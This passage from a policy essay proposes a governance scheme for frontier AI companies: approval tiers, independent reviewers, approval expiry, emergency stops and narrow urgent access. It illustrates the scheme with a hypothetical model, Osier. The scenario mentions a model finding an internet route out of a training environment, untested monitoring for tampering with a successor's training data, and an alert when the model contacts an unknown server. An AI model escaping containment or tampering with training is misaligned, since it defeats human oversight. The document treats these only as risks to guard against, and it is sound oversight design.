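| | Extreme | Board | Outside team | As for serious, plus safety case and dissent report | After 30 days |
| Public release | Routine | Product director | Safety researcher from another team | Standard tests | After 12 months |
| | Serious | Chief executive | Chief risk officer | Safety case, dissent report and tests of the safeguards | After 6 months |
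| | Extreme | Board | Outside team | As for serious, plus the outside team's own tests | After 90 days |
| Release of the weights | Routine | Chief executive | Chief risk officer | Tests of copies retrained to be harmful | After 30 days if unused |
| | Serious | Board | Outside team | As for routine, plus a safety case that assumes users remove every safeguard | After 30 days if unused |
| | Extreme | Nobody | None | None would be enough | Not applicable |
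| Relaxing a safeguard | Routine | Head of security | Safety researcher from another team | Reason, and what else would catch the same problem | After 6 months |
| | Serious | Chief executive | Chief risk officer | As for routine, plus results of a small trial | After 90 days |
| | Extreme | Board | Outside team | As for serious, plus the outside team's own tests | After 14 days |

Releasing the weights needs a more senior approver than other decisions about the same model because the company cannot recall the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly recommends that human oversight of AI agents reflect how reversible, risky and sensitive an action is. Internal deployment has its own rows because, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out, it does not get the public scrutiny that often pushes companies to fix a released product.

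The more senior the approver, the more independent the reviewer must be. A chief executive has more authority than a research director but also more to gain from a launch, so review by a colleague from another team is no longer a sufficient check on the decision.

Senior people may not understand what they are approving. Directors usually work part-time and depend on executives for information, and few of them could find a flaw in a hacking test. Under the scheme, they decide whether a risk is worth taking, and the reviewer does the technical checking. They also hear directly from whoever wrote the dissent report, rather than through an executive. If the directors still cannot explain in their own words what could go wrong, they should not approve the request.

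### The case for one decision-maker

Many chief executives would say the scheme involves too many people, and there are good reasons to leave every decision to one person. Schuett quotes a common criticism of the model he recommends: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Several reviewers may defer to one another, whereas someone who will take the blame alone has a strong reason to read the file.

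A single decision-maker can also weigh a model's benefits against its dangers. Someone who can only refuse gets blamed for accidents but rarely for delaying a medical discovery by a year, so they may refuse too often. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a similar problem with surgeons who keep their death rates down by turning away the sickest patients. A committee can settle on a compromise that no member would have defended alone. If one person decides, staff get a quick answer, and it is clear whom the public should question and whom the board can dismiss.

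These arguments are convincing for decisions about routine and serious models, so the scheme gives each of those decisions a single approver, whom *Clear, Compelling Arguments* would call the risk owner. The reviewer gives a written opinion before the decision, and the approver has to answer it. A chief risk officer who thinks the chief executive is making a serious mistake can send the decision to the board but cannot veto it.

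The arguments are weaker for extreme models because they depend on holding someone to account afterwards, and dismissing a chief executive does not undo the deaths a model has caused. A chief executive whose company might fail if a rival launched first may also accept a risk that nobody outside the company would. The scheme therefore requires the outside team to agree that the evidence supports the safety case and, separately, the board to agree that the residual risk is worth taking. The chief executive makes the request and is responsible for its completeness.

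Giving the two bodies different questions should make it harder for each to shift responsibility to the other, though directors may still treat the outside team's agreement as an answer to both questions. The outside team also has to inspect the systems itself, or both bodies could rely on the same account, as the minister and the judge both relied on MI5's.

An approver may never use its power to block a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Under the scheme, an extreme model cannot go ahead until the outside team has agreed in writing, so the team cannot avoid a confrontation by staying silent. To check that the team does not simply agree to everything, the company publishes how many decisions changed after a challenge, which Rosenbacke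 and colleagues consider more informative than how many were stopped. Internal auditors also occasionally submit a deliberately flawed proposal to see whether the team catches it, as Pistillo and colleagues suggest.

The six people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. Working full-time, they could have done this in about three weeks. A three-week delay is significant in an industry where a major model comes out about every 110 days, a figure that Gomez and colleagues cite. Reviewers can reduce the delay by starting while the model is still in training.

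### When an approval runs out

An approval ends on the date in the table, or earlier if any of these things happens:

- Staff want to give the model new users, tools or permissions that the approver did not consider.
- New tests show that the model is more capable than the approver believed.
- A safeguard that the approver relied on turns out not to work.

The second condition matters because companies are always trying to make their models more capable. DeepMind's safety case relied partly on Gemini's limited awareness of its own situation. But the reviewers noted that this awareness makes a product more useful, so the company had a reason to increase it. They recommended that the safety case explain what behaviour would invalidate it.

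Unlike British surveillance approvals, approvals in this scheme last for less time as the stakes rise, because attackers keep finding new ways around safeguards and a mistake could do more harm before the next review. The board can lengthen later approvals if the safeguards keep working, but the tier stays the same. If a public product's approval expires, the company goes back to the last version that still has approval. Reviewers start each renewal a month early so that customers do not lose the product because of late paperwork.

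The auditors re-examine a random sample of past routine decisions and every past decision about a serious or extreme model, because there are too few of the latter for a sample to reveal much. They bring in specialists who had no part in the original decision and do not know its outcome, since the outcome does not reliably show whether the decision was sensible. The specialists work from the original test records and judge the decision on what people could have known at the time.

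### Quick to stop, slow to start

Any employee on call can stop a run or cut off access to a model without asking anyone. Toyota similarly lets any assembly worker pull a cord to halt the line, and nobody may punish them for it.

Staff need to act on a problem quickly as well as notice it quickly. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which the monitoring system flagged a model's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI now allows 30 minutes for ruling out a false alarm. The scheme removes that allowance for an extreme model, so staff stop first and investigate afterwards.

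A large incident could also produce more alerts than people can read. Anthropic's staff review about 50 alerts a week. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that clearing 5,000 at that rate could take years, though people would presumably work faster in an emergency. Under the scheme, the affected jobs stop automatically if alerts go unread for more than an hour.

Restarting a model is harder than stopping it. If the alarm was false, a duty officer on the chief risk officer's staff can approve the restart the same day. If the model broke out of its limits, the request goes back to the original approver with new evidence. Stopping a public product can cause harm, for instance to a hospital that relies on it, so staff switch customers to an older approved version where they can.

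Urgent permission to go ahead is much narrower, because a mistaken permission can do far more harm than a mistaken stop. All of these conditions apply:

- Waiting would endanger people or important systems. Lost sales do not count, and neither does a deadline that the company set itself.
- The company can withdraw the access it grants, which rules out releasing the weights.
- The chief executive gives permission in place of the board, or a deputy named in advance gives it in place of the chief executive. It has to be in writing.
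- Access ends automatically after 72 hours unless the usual approver and reviewer have ratified it.

Urgent interception in Britain has a similar deadline. The system notifies the usual approver and reviewer as soon as access begins, so ratification does not depend on the people who asked for the access.

### One model from training to release

Suppose a company wants to train a model called Osier. The chief risk officer's staff look at results from smaller models and cannot rule out that Osier could help criminals carry out major cyberattacks, so they put it in the serious tier. The chief executive approves the first half of the training run.

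At the halfway point, Osier solves 14 of 40 difficult hacking tasks. The company decided in advance that a score of 20 would make a model extreme, so the head of research asks the chief executive to approve the second half. But a safety researcher who reads the test records finds that a time limit cut off 12 of the tasks before Osier finished. If Osier had solved six of those, it would have reached 20. The head of research thinks this very unlikely, because the unfinished tasks were among the hardest.

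The chief risk officer's staff move Osier to the extreme tier until someone has repeated the 12 tasks without the time limit. This takes nine days, and training stays paused throughout. Osier solves five of the tasks, which brings its total to 19. The head of research says the matter is settled because 19 is below 20. The staff disagree, because a model's score can easily vary by a task or two from one attempt to the next. Repeating the whole test many times could settle the question but would take another month, so the staff keep Osier in the extreme tier.

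The second half of the run therefore needs both the board and the outside team to agree. The outside team has the company's best existing model attack the training environment, and the model finds a route to the internet through a server that distributes software updates. Engineers take four days to close it. The board then approves 30 days of training and later renews the approval once.

After training, the board lets 60 engineers use Osier for 30 days. In the second week, one group wants Osier to start training runs by itself. The board did not consider this, so the group has to make a new request. The outside team refuses because nobody has tested whether the monitors would notice Osier tampering with its successor's training data. The engineers continue to start each run themselves.

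At 2 a.m., a junior engineer sees an alert that Osier has contacted an unknown server, and she stops all of Osier's work. The server belongs to a new supplier that someone forgot to add to the approved list, so the duty officer allows a restart at 9 a.m. The company has lost seven hours of work, but the engineer's manager thanks her for stopping Osier.

Before the release, the dissent report's author notices that staff tested Osier's filters only in English. When they repeat the tests in ten other languages, the filters fail badly in two of them. Fixing this takes two weeks.

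Meanwhile, criminals start exploiting a flaw in software that many hospitals use. The national cybersecurity agency asks for Osier's help in finding related flaws. The chief executive gives 12 named analysts access for 72 hours, on the company's own servers. On the third day the board and the outside team ratify the decision and extend the access for two weeks, but only for work on the hospital software.

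A rival releases a similar model the same week. The head of sales asks for urgent permission to launch Osier early and points out, correctly, that the company did not choose the rival's launch date. But the delay puts nobody in danger, so the request has to wait for the board's ordinary decision. A week later the board approves the release for 90 days, with the most dangerous hacking abilities switched off for ordinary customers.

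### If rivals do not follow

Repeating the test, repairing the training environment and working on the filters delayed Osier by 27 days. A rival without these rules could have launched first in that time, and if it had taken less care, the public would have been no safer.

Much of the scheme would still be worth adopting even if no other company did so. Having staff with no stake in the outcome set the tier, giving approvals an end date and letting junior employees stop a run should require fairly few resources. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company can also publish who holds each power without waiting for its competitors, since this reveals nothing about how its models work.

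The outside team's power to block a model is harder for one company to accept on its own. Rosenbacke and colleagues would leave such binding limits to a later contract, and eventually a law, because a limit that binds only the first company to adopt it puts that company at a disadvantage. Until its main rivals accept the same limit, a company could let its board make the final decision on extreme models and have the outside team publish its advice. This would be a weaker check, because directors also have a duty to the company's investors, but they would have to explain publicly why they ignored any warning.

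Some of the delay would also benefit the company. Without the review, it would have released Osier with filters that failed in two languages, and would probably have learned about the failures from an attacker.
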